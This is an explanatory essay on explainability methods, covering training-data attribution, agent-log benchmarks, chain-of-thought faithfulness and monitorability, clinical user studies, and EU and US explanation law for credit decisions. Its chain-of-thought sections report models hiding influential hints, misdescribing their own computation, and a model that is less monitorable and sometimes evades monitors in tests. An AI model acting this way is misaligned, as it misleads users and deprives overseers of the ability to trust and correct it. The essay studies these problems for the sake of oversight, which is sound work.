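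$$\cos\big(\bar a(p,r_1)-\bar a(p,r_0),\ \ \bar a(p_d,r_d^+)-\bar a(p_d,r_d^-)\big)$$

Here $\bar a$ is the average activity in the earlier version of the model, and $p_d$ is the prompt of the training pair. A high score means the pair pushed the model in the direction its behaviour changed.

Xiao and Aranguri grouped prompts and training pairs with similar scores and read the groups. Some showed harmless changes, such as bold headings and longer replies to greetings. In another, the model had begun to comply with harmful requests, and the matching training pairs ranked compliance above refusal. Grouping revealed a fault that nobody had been looking for, as it had with Lapuschkin and colleagues' heat maps.

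A similarity score can't show that these pairs caused the behaviour, so the researchers changed the data and retrained the model. They ranked the pairs in several ways, then either removed the top-ranked pairs or switched which response in each pair counted as better. The table shows how often the retrained models gave harmful responses to 120 test prompts, as judged by a language model. With the original data, the rate was 7.6%.

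| Change to the training data | Random pairs | Gradient similarity | Internal activity | Language model's toxicity ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove 3,000 pairs | 6.8% | 3.8% | 5.1% | 3.5% |
| Remove 30,000 pairs | 6.7% | 5.8% | 2.9% | 3.6% |
| Switch 30,000 pairs | 5.0% | 2.5% | 1.7% | 3.7% |

The method based on internal activity gave the best result, but having a language model rate the responses for toxicity worked nearly as well for removal. Once the researchers knew what the fault was, they could have found many of the bad pairs by looking for harmful text, though this would have cost about $500 instead of $30. Attribution was more valuable for discovering the fault. Switching 30,000 pairs also lowered the model's score on a mathematics test from 72.5% to 68.2%.

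The ranking also showed that some of the 20 language models that wrote the training responses produced far more than their share of the bad pairs. Removing all the data from the four worst reduced the harmful rate to 2.3%, with almost no effect on mathematics. A developer could use this result to decide which models to drop as sources. An outside auditor could rarely repeat the analysis, because it requires the training data and intermediate versions of the model. Xiao and Aranguri say that OLMo is the only recent, competitive open model for which these are available.

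### Which step went wrong?

An agent's log usually records what it wrote, what it did and what results it received, so its steps are readable, but it is hard to find the one that mattered. In *From Features to Actions*, Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026) argue that attributions can't reliably identify that step, but a review of the log can. They began with classifiers that distinguish IT job advertisements from others. When they altered the data slightly, the ranking of important words stayed much the same for a simple classifier (rank correlation 0.86) but changed more for a neural network (0.61). These figures measure stability and don't show whether either ranking was faithful to how the classifier worked.

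The researchers then collected 50 runs of an airline customer-service agent and 33 runs of a web assistant. GPT-5 read each log, without being told whether the agent had succeeded, and marked which of six kinds of fault it contained. In the airline runs, the clearest sign of trouble was that the agent lost track of the current state of the task. GPT-5 found this fault in 53% of failed runs and 19% of successful ones. (The published percentages fit 19 failures and 31 successes, although the paper reports 22 and 28.)

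To compare this with attribution, Chaduvula and colleagues trained a small model to predict success from the six marks and applied SHAP to it. SHAP ranked the faults sensibly overall but couldn't show where a particular run had gone wrong, because the marks contain no information about individual steps. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well attribution would work on the log itself. The researchers also didn't compare GPT-5's marks with known causes of failure, so the success of the log review is partly assumed.

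*AgentHallu* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that assumption. The researchers asked 13 language models to read agents' logs and find the step responsible for a wrong answer, defined as the earliest step whose correction would have led to the right answer. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, found it in 41.1% of cases. GPT-5 found it in 32.7% of cases overall and 23.9% in runs of eleven steps or more. When the fault was in how the agent used a tool, the five commercial models averaged 11.6%. The researchers left out runs that were easy to judge and tested models from 2025, so newer models may do considerably better on ordinary logs.

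*Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, August 2026) applies attribution directly to agent logs. Its benchmark has 1,351 runs in which an agent carried out a task, did something unsafe or refused a request, each labelled with the main cause of that behaviour. Leave-one-out, the better of two simple methods, ranked the labelled cause first in 53.7% of runs. It removes earlier steps one at a time and measures how much less likely the behaviour becomes.

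For unsafe actions, leave-one-out was right 85.2% of the time when the cause came immediately before the action, but only 36.8% when it was further back. For ordinary tasks with a more distant cause, it was right 12.0% of the time. The agent's later steps may repeat much of the user's request, so removing the original changes little, as with the two mentions of warfarin. The other method adds the steps in order and records the change after each one. It did better on the same ordinary tasks, at 46.9%, probably because it records the effect of the request before any later step repeats it.

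### Attributions that come in order

An action can have several causes, and the relevant one depends on the question. If an airline agent cancels a booking, a compliance officer may ask which rule allowed it, while the customer may ask where the agent got the booking number. *Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, 2026) introduces A³Bench, a benchmark built from 1,396 questions like these. Each answer consists of a source, where the relevant rule or information first appears, and the steps that link it to the action. For the compliance officer, the answer might start with a rule about the number of passengers, followed by the step where the agent applies it, the customer's confirmation, and the cancellation.

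Their method uses small language models to compare the agent's action with an alternative that lacks the aspect in question, such as proceeding without that booking number. It calculates which parts of the log the comparison is most sensitive to, and gives more weight to parts that resemble the question. In a test on 1,041 of the questions, it found the right source 64.5% of the time, compared with 60.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best of the larger models tested. Both recovered exactly the right set of intermediate steps only about 30% of the time. The method was right 85.9% of the time about which rule applied, but only 36.5% of the time about where a value such as a booking number came from, because it often chose a later step that repeated the value.

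| Benchmark | What the method must find | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| AgentHallu, January 2026 | The step responsible for a wrong answer | 41.1% |
| Chen and colleagues' benchmark, August 2026 | The main cause of an action or refusal | 53.7% |
| A³Bench, September 2026 | The source for one aspect of an action | 64.5% |

The scores aren't directly comparable because the tasks and runs differ. The correct answers are also open to some dispute. On A³Bench, human reviewers flagged 17.6% of the questions because another source was plausible.

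A³Bench's ordered evidence provides part of the chain that a heat map lacks. A compliance officer can compare each step with the log and point to one that doesn't follow. But the chain describes how information moved through the log, which may not be how the agent reached its decision. The small models had no access to the agent's internal workings, and some that behaved less like the agent were better at finding the labelled source. The agent might have cancelled the booking even without the rule. To find out, someone would have to remove the rule and run the agent again.

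Researchers can instead use attribution graphs to look for a chain of reasoning inside the model. They extract features with tools such as sparse autoencoders and name each feature after the kind of text that activates it. For a given prompt, software estimates how strongly each active feature raises or lowers the activity of features in later layers, and draws the strongest links. For the warning about ibuprofen, a graph might lead from "warfarin" to "blood thinner" to "bleeding risk" and then to the word "avoid". A developer could test this chain by suppressing the "bleeding risk" feature and checking whether the model still gives the warning.

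Such a graph is a borderline case. It has an order and something like intermediate conclusions, but its links represent strengths of influence rather than reasons, and the names of its features are people's interpretations. It also leaves out weaker links that may matter together. Chaduvula and colleagues note that such methods explain a single step of a model's computation, while an agent's run may contain thousands. Even a short list of useful features can be hard to use. Guo and colleagues found that their simulated auditor ignored most of the information in such a list.

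### Tests with people

Almost all of these results come from automatic scoring or comparison with labels, and experiments on what users do with the explanations are rare. *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (Pafla, Larson and Hancock, 2024) reports one in which 136 people judged an AI's answers to questions about short texts. The explanations included heat maps over the text from methods such as Integrated Gradients, passages that other people had highlighted, and written explanations from ChatGPT. Two control groups saw no explanation. Performance didn't differ significantly between any conditions.

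This is a little surprising, since the answers were in the text and a good highlight should have made them easy to check. But the texts were short enough to read in full, so highlights may not have saved much effort. Participants found the human highlights more helpful than the heat maps. Integrated Gradients received the lowest ratings for helpfulness and trust, but the people who saw it performed best, although the difference was not statistically significant. People who trusted the AI less tended to do better. The AI was wrong half the time by design, which favored distrustful participants, so this relationship might disappear or reverse with a more accurate system.

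The labelling of AgentHallu gives some idea of how hard it is for people to find the step where an agent went wrong. The ten annotators had training in AI and were given the correct answers, along with language models' suggestions about which step was at fault. Even so, they initially agreed on the responsible step in only 77.9% of cases. A hospital employee reviewing an agent's log usually wouldn't know the correct answer, or even whether the agent had made a mistake.

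## Does a readable chain of reasoning serve oversight better?

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, by Barez, Wu and colleagues, gives the example of a language model finding the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm. The model writes that it needs the third side, that $c^2=25+144=169$, that $c$ is therefore 13 cm, and that the perimeter is 5 + 12 + 13 = 30 cm. A reader can check each step separately. If the model had written that the square root of 169 is 16, she could spot the error, correct it and work out the right answer from there.

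The same should hold for written steps about an X-ray, whereas a heat map gives the radiologist no statement to dispute. But written steps only have this advantage if people check them, and for debugging they must also reflect how the model reached its answer.

### Three kinds of advice for radiologists

Spitzer and colleagues tested how written reasoning affects diagnosis in a study of 101 American radiologists, who averaged 13.6 years of medical experience. Each radiologist saw 20 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s Image Challenge and typed a diagnosis for each. The cases included a short description of the patient and one or two CT or MRI images. The researchers randomly assigned the radiologists to work alone or with one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4, and left GPT-4's mistakes in the advice.

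| Advice | Radiologists | Average length | GPT-4's own accuracy | Gain over no advice, in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | – | – | – |
| One diagnosis, with little or no explanation | 24 | 63 words | 75% | 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) |
| Five possible diagnoses, each with a short reason | 30 | 209 words | 65% for the first, 80% for any of the five | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) |
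| Chain of thought | 23 | 189 words | 80% | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) |

Radiologists who saw the chain of thought were also 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only a diagnosis (0.3 to 14.2), and 9.7 points more accurate than those who saw a list of five diagnoses (3.2 to 16.3). The list was slightly longer than the chain of thought, so the amount of text can't explain why radiologists did worse with the list. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped physicians identify and correct GPT-4's errors.

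### Did the radiologists catch more errors?

The rest of their data give little support for that conclusion. GPT-4 got 16 of the 20 cases right when it wrote out its reasoning and 15 when it gave only a diagnosis, so radiologists who followed all its advice would have gained 5 percentage points without checking anything.

The researchers tried to separate the effect of the format from the effect of better advice. When they adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct, the chain of thought still had a significant advantage over the plain diagnosis. But the advantage was not significant in cases where correctness was the same in all three formats. In those cases, accuracy was about 94% with the chain of thought, 90% with a plain diagnosis and 96% with the list of five. They note that this comparison leaves out cases where the advice made a larger difference. Accuracy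 of 90% also left little room to improve.

The most relevant result for oversight is that when GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were both wrong, radiologists followed the diagnosis 30.4% of the time with a chain of thought and 30.6% with a plain diagnosis. So there is no sign that the steps helped radiologists catch more mistakes. This is weak evidence, because GPT-4 was wrong in only four cases with the chain of thought and five with the plain diagnosis, and they weren't all the same cases.

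Nearly all of the 7.2-point advantage seems to come from cases where GPT-4 was right, according to a rough estimate from the published percentages. By agreeing with correct advice, radiologists averaged about 14.8 right answers out of 20 with the chain of thought and 13.3 with the plain diagnosis, a difference of about 7 percentage points. This was partly because GPT-4 was right in one more case with the chain of thought, and partly because radiologists accepted its correct diagnoses more often. Chanda and colleagues' second skin cancer study had a similar pattern.

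The radiologists may not have examined the steps very closely. When the diagnosis was right, they followed it 90.8% of the time if the explanation was also right and 94.0% of the time if it contained errors. These percentages are consistent with eight cases of each kind. Perhaps the radiologists recognised the diagnosis from the images and ignored the faulty reasoning. That would be sensible, but it would mean that the images convinced them, rather than the steps.

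The chain of thought did much better than the list. With the list, radiologists followed 80.0% of the wrong first diagnoses that came with wrong explanations. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options make people feel the list is complete, so they stop thinking of alternatives. The experiment is therefore good evidence against this kind of list, and weaker evidence that written steps help people catch errors.

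None of the groups did as well as GPT-4 alone, so the experiment doesn't show complementary performance. The model was also an early 2024 version, already old when the radiologists took part in late 2025. A newer model would probably make fewer mistakes, but its wrong explanations might be harder to recognize as wrong. Since no group saw a saliency map, the experiment can't show whether reasoning steps are better than saliency maps.

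### Written reasons and heat maps on the same X-rays

Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024), in *Fool Me Once?*, made that comparison with short written reasons. They recruited 85 doctors and medical students who could read chest X-rays, most of them not specialist radiologists. For each X-ray, an AI suggested one finding, such as pneumonia, and the participants said whether it was present. Each participant judged 20 X-rays with the suggestion alone, 20 with a Grad-CAM heat map, 20 with a written reason and 20 with both. The AI was right 70% of the time.

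Overall, accuracy didn't differ significantly between the four conditions. But when the AI was wrong, people were 6.2 points less accurate with the written reason than with the heat map, and 7.3 points less accurate than with both together. They agreed with the AI 67.3% of the time when they saw only the written reason, compared with an average of 63.8% in the other conditions. Text seems to have made them more willing to agree with the AI in general, which helped when the AI was right but gave a poor explanation.

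Participants nevertheless liked the written reasons best and the heat maps least. They thought the AI with heat maps was 17% less accurate than the one with text, although the same classifier made both sets of suggestions. A hospital that chose between explanations by asking its staff would probably choose the written reasons, which led to more over-reliance.

Three radiologists had rated how much correct clinical information each explanation contained. Explanations were most useful when good ones came with right suggestions and poor ones with wrong suggestions. In those cases, people did 4.5 points better with text and a heat map than with the heat map alone, and 7.1 points better than with text alone. When the explanation's quality didn't match the suggestion's correctness, heat maps lowered accuracy by 4.9 points. As with the mushrooms, the benefit depends on how often wrong suggestions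 come with explanations that look wrong, which a hospital can't choose.

These results seem less favourable to text than those of Spitzer and colleagues, but the texts were different. Kayser and colleagues' software chose a finding, then wrote a reason for it in the style of a radiology report. The reason might mention where an opacity was and how severe it looked, but it didn't reach a conclusion through several steps. A longer chain gives a reader more places to notice a mistake, but also more text that could persuade them. Neither experiment compared a full chain with a heat map. Pafla and colleagues compared ChatGPT's explanations with heat maps over short texts and found no significant difference in performance.

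### Steps that the model did not use

Barez and colleagues argued in 2025 that chain of thought is neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability. They found that 244 of 1,000 recent papers involving chain of thought treated it as a way to interpret models, including 16 of 42 medical papers. In their view, a faithful chain must be sound and include everything relevant that led to the answer, and the answer must depend on the steps. If someone can reverse a step without changing the answer, that step wasn't a reason for it.

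The triangle shows how a chain can omit the cause of an error. Suppose the prompt contains the false hint "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm". The model may copy 32 into its last step without mentioning the hint. A reader could find the mistake but couldn't tell from the text what caused it, so a developer might look for a fault in the model's arithmetic.

Several earlier measurements support the claim that a readable chain isn't sufficient:

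- When researchers arranged multiple-choice questions so that the right answer was always in the same position, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often chose that position on later questions. Accuracy fell by as much as 36%, and the explanations never mentioned the position.
- When a prompt contained a hint that influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in about 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in about 39%.
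- Models sometimes make a mistake in one step and use the correct value later without comment. For example, a model may calculate the triangle's third side as 16 and then add 13.
- Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 partly by using stored patterns for sums of roughly that size. Asked how it got the answer, it described adding digit by digit and carrying the one.

The evidence that a readable chain of reasoning isn't necessary is less direct. Some models solve problems they previously failed when they can produce meaningless filler, such as a row of dots, before answering, so the extra computation can help even when the text carries no reasoning. In principle, researchers could also explain an answer by studying the network's internal activity, though Barez and colleagues acknowledge that current tools require substantial resources and are hard to interpret.

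Newer models vary widely in how often their reasoning acknowledges a hint that changed their answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 openly available reasoning models on 498 multiple-choice questions, with and without hints such as a user's suggested answer. When a hint changed the answer, Seed-1.6-Flash acknowledged it in 39.7% of its chains of reasoning, the lowest share, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale in 89.9%, the highest. A model's family and training method predicted this share better than its size did.

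A keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts, compared with 28.6% of the final answers shown to users. A doctor who sees only the final answer, or a tidied summary of the reasoning, could therefore miss a reason that affected the answer.

These percentages also depend on who or what does the scoring. Young reports that three automatic methods gave overall rates up to 12.9 points apart for the same 10,276 cases, and that agreement between them was close to chance for hints from a user. The test also checks only whether a chain mentions the hint, which doesn't show whether the rest of the chain is accurate.

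Barez and colleagues suggest testing a chain by removing or rewording a step and checking whether the answer changes. But a model may have several ways to reach the same answer. If someone deletes "144 = 12 × 12" from an explanation of why the square root of 144 is 12, the model still answers 12. This shows that the step wasn't needed, but the model may still have used it. The altered text may also be so unlike what the model normally writes that its response is weak evidence of how it reasons.

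### Can unfaithful text still be useful?

Fok and Weld argue that an unfaithful chain can be good enough for checking a single answer. Barez and colleagues discuss this view but warn that it may lead to over-trust when the stakes are high.

A chain may also reveal bad behaviour without describing every cause of it. Researchers call a behaviour monitorable if a person or a program can detect it from the available text more accurately than a simple baseline would. Baker and colleagues argue, according to Young, that chains of thought can remain highly informative for this purpose even when they aren't entirely faithful. On some hard tasks, the model may need the written steps to reach its answer, which would make them part of the computation.

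*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) gives a necessary condition for a monitor that reads the prompt and the chain:

$$I(Z;O\mid X)>0$$

$X$ is the prompt, $Z$ the chain of thought and $O$ the model's final answer or action. The left side measures how much a reader could learn about the output from the chain, beyond what she could predict from the prompt. If it is zero, reading the chain can't improve her judgement of what the model will do, but a real monitor may fail to use the information even when it is above zero.

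Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) describe such a failure in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*. They had a jury of three language models judge other models' analyses of security flaws in computer code. The jury received the code, the reasoning, the answer and a reference answer, and labelled each analysis correct, partially correct or incorrect. Its labels were right for 42% of DeepSeek-14B's analyses, while labelling every analysis "correct" would have been right for 53%. Across analyses from three models, the jury recognised only 4 of the 34 incorrect ones.

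According to one analysis, null characters, which mark the end of a piece of text in memory, would make a program reserve too little space for a copy. All three jurors accepted this claim. Two human reviewers rejected it because the functions that measure and copy the text stop at the same null character. The false step was written out in the analysis, but spotting it required knowing how those functions work. Even the human reviewers agreed only moderately across the full set of analyses.

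Success in monitoring doesn't prove that the reasoning text helped, either. In a second study by Li and colleagues, a monitor correctly identified which answers a model had changed after a hint from an authority, but a rule based only on the final answer did equally well. On other tasks, the text does seem to help. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) reports that monitors that saw only a model's actions scored much lower than monitors that read its chain of thought. It tested two small models, so the size of the benefit may differ for larger ones.

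The text can also become less informative from one model to the next. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. The system card calls the decrease "substantial", according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes the card's explanation that Astra's chain of thought is less likely to contain the incriminating information that OpenAI's standard tests look for. OpenAI also found that Astra could sometimes evade monitoring in tests that encouraged it to do so.

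Although Astra is less monitorable than Sol, OpenAI says that it violates safety and security restrictions less often overall. The decline in monitorability does mean that developers can't assume a monitor that worked on one model will work on its successor. OpenAI concludes that it needs ways to audit models beyond reading their chains of thought. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) proposes that developers report on five conditions that must all hold for chain-of-thought monitoring to work.

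Some future models may write fewer readable steps. Astra's looped design lets the network repeat part of its computation before producing more text. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts worry less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further, until nobody can read a model's reasoning steps.

### How the two families compare

| | Attributions and examples | Written steps |
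|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | A known formula links the result to the model or its data, but the result depends on settings such as the baseline or the measure of similarity. | The text is another output of the model and may leave out what influenced the answer. In Young's test, acknowledgement of hints ranged from about 40% to 90%. |
| Ease of checking | The reader usually has to supply the reason. Checking is easy when she can compare a highlight or a past case directly with something she knows. | The reader can accept or reject each step, if she has the knowledge and time. A false step can still get past several reviewers. |
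| Risk of persuasion | Heat maps led to less acceptance of wrong suggestions than short written reasons did in Kayser and colleagues' experiment. | Short reasons increased over-reliance there. With GPT-4's longer chains, radiologists accepted wrong diagnoses about as often as with a plain diagnosis. |
| Cost of reading | A heat map added 3.6 seconds to the average decision about an X-ray. | A short reason added 6.8 seconds. GPT-4's chain of thought was three times as long as its plain diagnosis. |

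For debugging, one advantage of attributions is that a developer can calculate them the same way for every model and image, even if the model writes nothing. Written steps can describe a fault that a heat map could only suggest, such as copying a hint, but steps not mentioning a fault isn't evidence that it's absent. In both cases, the developer still has to test the suspected cause.

Readable steps are better for checking an answer when they make it quick to verify. Otherwise, fluent reasons may just make the reader more likely to agree. A hospital can also use both kinds of explanation. In Kayser and colleagues' experiment, adding a heat map to the written reason took only 0.3 seconds more per X-ray, and people were 7.3 points more accurate when the AI was wrong.

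## Can they hold anyone to account for a decision?

Someone whose loan application is rejected usually can't check the explanation she is given, whereas a radiologist who doubts a heat map can look at the X-ray and a developer can run the model again. Her explanation comes in a letter from a company that chose the software, the explanation method and the wording, and that stands to lose if the letter helps her challenge the decision.

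### From scores to a letter

Suppose a lender's software awards points for five factors and approves anyone with at least 100. An applicant gets 92. The table compares her with people who only just passed and with everyone who applied.

| Factor | Her points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt compared with income | 14 | 24 | 26 |
| Missed payments | 20 | 21 | 35 |
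| Length of residence | 8 | 15 | 16 |
| Age of oldest account | 22 | 18 | 20 |
| Income | 28 | 23 | 24 |
| Total | 92 | 101 | 121 |

Because the total is a plain sum, the attributions are easy to calculate. If the software fills in missing factors from a comparison group, the Shapley value of each factor is

$$\phi_i=s_i-\bar{s}_i$$

where $s_i$ is her points for the factor and $\bar{s}_i$ is the group's average. Compared with people who just passed, her debt scores −10, her length of residence −7 and her missed payments −1. Compared with all applicants, her missed payments score −15, her debt −12 and her length of residence −8.

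To write the letter, the lender ranks the negative scores and leaves out the numbers. If it gives two reasons, they are "debt compared with income" and "length of residence" under the first comparison, and "missed payments" and "debt compared with income" under the second. Both letters accurately describe the same score.

The difference matters if her record contains an error. Suppose one of the missed payments belongs to a stranger with a similar name, and removing it would add 10 points, giving her 102 and the loan. The second letter would give her a reason to check her payment record. The first doesn't mention it, because people who narrowly passed have usually missed payments too. So a factor can decide a case even if it is common among people who passed.

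She might instead object to the rule, because counting length of residence penalises people who move for work. The first letter shows that the lender counted it, which is enough for her to raise the objection but not to win it, since only the lender knows how much weight the factor has and whether it predicts repayment.

If she wants to change her behaviour, a list of factors is of little use without amounts. She needs recourse, meaning something she can do to reverse the decision, and a counterfactual explanation can provide it. The software searches for the easiest change that would have been enough:

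$$\min_{x'}\ c(x,x')\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x')\ge 100$$

Here $x$ is her application, $x'$ is an altered version, $f$ is the score and $c$ measures how hard the change would be. If every 1,000 of debt lowers her score by 3 points, paying off 3,000 would raise it to 101. If each year at her address adds 2 points, another four years would raise it to 100. Neither letter includes the 8 points she was short or how hard each change would be.

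But the lender also chooses $c$, and so decides which change she hears about. A letter that mentioned only the debt would be true, but she wouldn't learn from it about the wrong payment. The calculation changes one factor and holds the others fixed, but in practice changing one may change others. If she pays off the debt by closing her oldest account and loses 6 points for that, she ends up with 95. Even if she does everything right, the lender could have retrained its model in the meantime.

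Suing for discrimination requires evidence of how the lender treats different groups. Suppose it approves 60% of applicants born in the country and 40% of those born abroad. Refused applicants from both groups could receive identical letters giving length of residence as the reason, and no single letter would reveal the gap in approval rates.

| What she wants to do | What a ranked list gives her | What a counterfactual adds | What she still needs |
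|---|---|---|---|
| Correct an error | A place to look, if the wrong entry is on the list | Whether a correction would have changed the result | The data the lender used |
| Contest the rule | Confirmation that the factor counted | How large a change in it would have mattered | Evidence on whether it predicts repayment |
| Change her behaviour | Very little | A target | An assurance that the rule will stay the same |
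| Sue for discrimination | A lead, if a factor could stand in for origin or sex | Whether that factor alone made the difference | Results for many applicants |

### What European law requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the main European law on personal data. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company can still automate some decisions, such as those necessary for a contract, but the person can then ask for human intervention, give her view and contest the result. Article 15 entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

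In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union explained what that phrase requires. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her not creditworthy. The agency told her it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The information it sent her, including a score, suggested her credit standing was very good.

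An Austrian court was asked to enforce a woman's right to an explanation from an agency that had scored her. The court appointed an expert to work out what the agency had to tell her. The expert wanted it to disclose the mathematical formula, the value it had given her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The agency would also have to list the scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the explanation.

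The Court of Justice instead held that she has a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data, in a concise and intelligible form that lets her contest the decision. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough. The Austrian court could, however, find it sufficient to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is in effect a counterfactual explanation. Her right to see the data and check that they are correct comes from a separate part of Article 15.

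European law therefore requires an account that she can use, not a chain of reasoning, and it even treats a complete chain as unsuitable. The words "actually applied" also require the account to be faithful. According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the account must let her understand which of her data the company used and how. When features are correlated, Shapley values can give credit to a factor the model never used, which would be hard to reconcile with that requirement.

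The agency had also argued that its method was a trade secret. The Court held that a company making this argument must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. An Austrian law that generally denied access when it would compromise a trade secret was therefore incompatible with the GDPR.

Article 13 of the EU's AI Act also requires developers of high-risk systems to make them transparent enough for the lender to interpret their output and use it appropriately. Under Article 14, the people who oversee a system must be able to interpret its output correctly and override it. Neither article requires attributions, examples or reasoning steps.

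Neither applies to credit scoring yet. In July 2026 the European Union postponed both through a set of amendments known as the AI Omnibus. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which, according to the National Law Review, include credit assessment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act entitles the applicant herself to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and of the decision's main elements (Springlex, *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, 2024). Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it also covers decisions that a person makes based on an AI's output. But it applies only to the uses listed in Annex III, so a patient wouldn't get this right merely because her hospital used a classifier that counts as a medical device.

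It is unclear when Article 86 takes effect. Holistic AI's *Article 113* gives the amended timetable, which sets 2 August 2026 as the general date and doesn't list Article 86 among the exceptions. *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, by the law firm Steptoe, confirms that obligations the Omnibus doesn't specifically address keep their old dates. On that reading, the right already exists. However, the rules that classify a system as high-risk have been postponed. Another amendment exempts operators of high-risk systems already in use before the postponed rules apply, unless the design changes significantly afterwards. Read literally, this amendment would leave applicants without the right against most lenders until at least December 2027.

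### What American law requires

American lenders have had to give reasons for much longer. The relevant rule is *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, published by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) as part of Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. A lender generally has 30 days from a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses credit, it must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can request them. Saying that she failed to reach a qualifying score isn't enough.

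Under the CFPB's official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, the lender only has to name the factors behind its decision. It must accurately describe factors it actually considered or scored, and include every principal reason. But it doesn't need to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It can write "length of residence" without adding that hers was too short, or "age of automobile" even if she can't see how her car's age relates to repaying a loan. The Bureau thinks more than four reasons are unlikely to help her.

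The interpretation also doesn't require a particular method. Its two examples are the comparisons in the table of points above, one with applicants at or slightly above the pass mark and the other with all applicants. It allows any other method that produces results substantially similar to either. A lender could therefore send our applicant either letter, and only one of them would lead her to the stranger's missed payment.

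The regulation and its interpretation remain in place, but in May 2025 the CFPB withdrew two circulars that gave guidance about AI and these notices, one on complex algorithms and one on sample forms (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*). Under the withdrawn position, as the law firm Krieg DeVault summarised it, a lender can't excuse itself by saying its technology is too opaque to understand. The withdrawal doesn't create such an excuse, because the rule has no exception for complicated models. NCLC (2025), a consumer law centre, explains how lawyers can still use the withdrawn documents in court.

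Suing has become harder because a Bureau rule in force since 21 July 2026 removes the "effects test" from Regulation B, as the law firm Cooley reports in *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. Under that test, a lending practice could count as discrimination because of its results, even if nobody intended them. Figures like the 60% and 40% in the loan example would have been central to such a case. But courts may not accept the Bureau's reading of the Act, as another firm, Greenberg Traurig, notes in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*.

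| Rule | Steps, factors or a usable account? | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | A usable account of what the system actually did with her data | In force |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Information that lets the lender interpret the output | From 2 December 2027 for credit scoring |
| AI Act, Article 14 | An overseer who can interpret and override the output | From 2 December 2027 for credit scoring |
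| AI Act, Article 86 | A usable account of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision | Unclear |
| Regulation B | Factors, without direction or weight | In force |

### When the lender chooses the explanation

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that explanations computed after the fact can't provide the transparency such laws require when the parties have opposed interests. A lender explaining a refusal has an interest in ending the matter, whereas a developer trying to understand her own model has every reason to choose the most informative method. Since one decision usually has many defensible explanations, and there is no agreed standard for picking the right one, the lender can choose whichever suits it.

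As the two letters show, this takes little dishonesty. A lender that finds disputes over payment records expensive could choose to compare applicants with people who just passed, and every letter it sent would still be accurate. Methods for explaining complex models give a company even more explanations to choose from, because they often rank different features as most important. A company willing to deceive can also design a model or its explanations so that the stated reasons look harmless.

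The applicant can't detect any of this from her letter. Someone with enough access to the model to detect it could test the model directly, so they would hardly need the lender's explanation.

A regulator could prescribe the comparison group, the treatment of missing factors and the number of reasons in advance, so that lenders couldn't choose them to suit their own interests. This would help, but the prescribed method could still be wrong for a particular person. For example, comparing our applicant with people who just passed would hide the applicant's error even if a regulator had prescribed that comparison. The lender would also still choose the model. Equally accurate models often produce the same output for different main reasons, so a lender could pick the model whose reasons are easiest to defend.

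Independent bodies can be given more access than customers. In the Austrian case, the Court addressed the trade-secret problem by letting an authority or court see information that the customer might not. The Omnibus lets the AI Office, the EU body that enforces parts of the AI Act, order companies to provide access to their systems and explain them. This power covers certain systems built on general-purpose models and those in very large online platforms, but not most credit scoring by banks, which other authorities still oversee. Public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality authorities, will also be able to obtain documentation that companies keep under the Act when their work requires it.

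An auditor with access to the system can run tests that the applicant can't. She can change the length of residence in thousands of real applications and count how many decisions change, or compare approval rates between groups. She can also check the letters, for example by lowering an applicant's debt when the letter cites debt and seeing whether the score rises. If it often doesn't, the letters are false, whatever method produced them.

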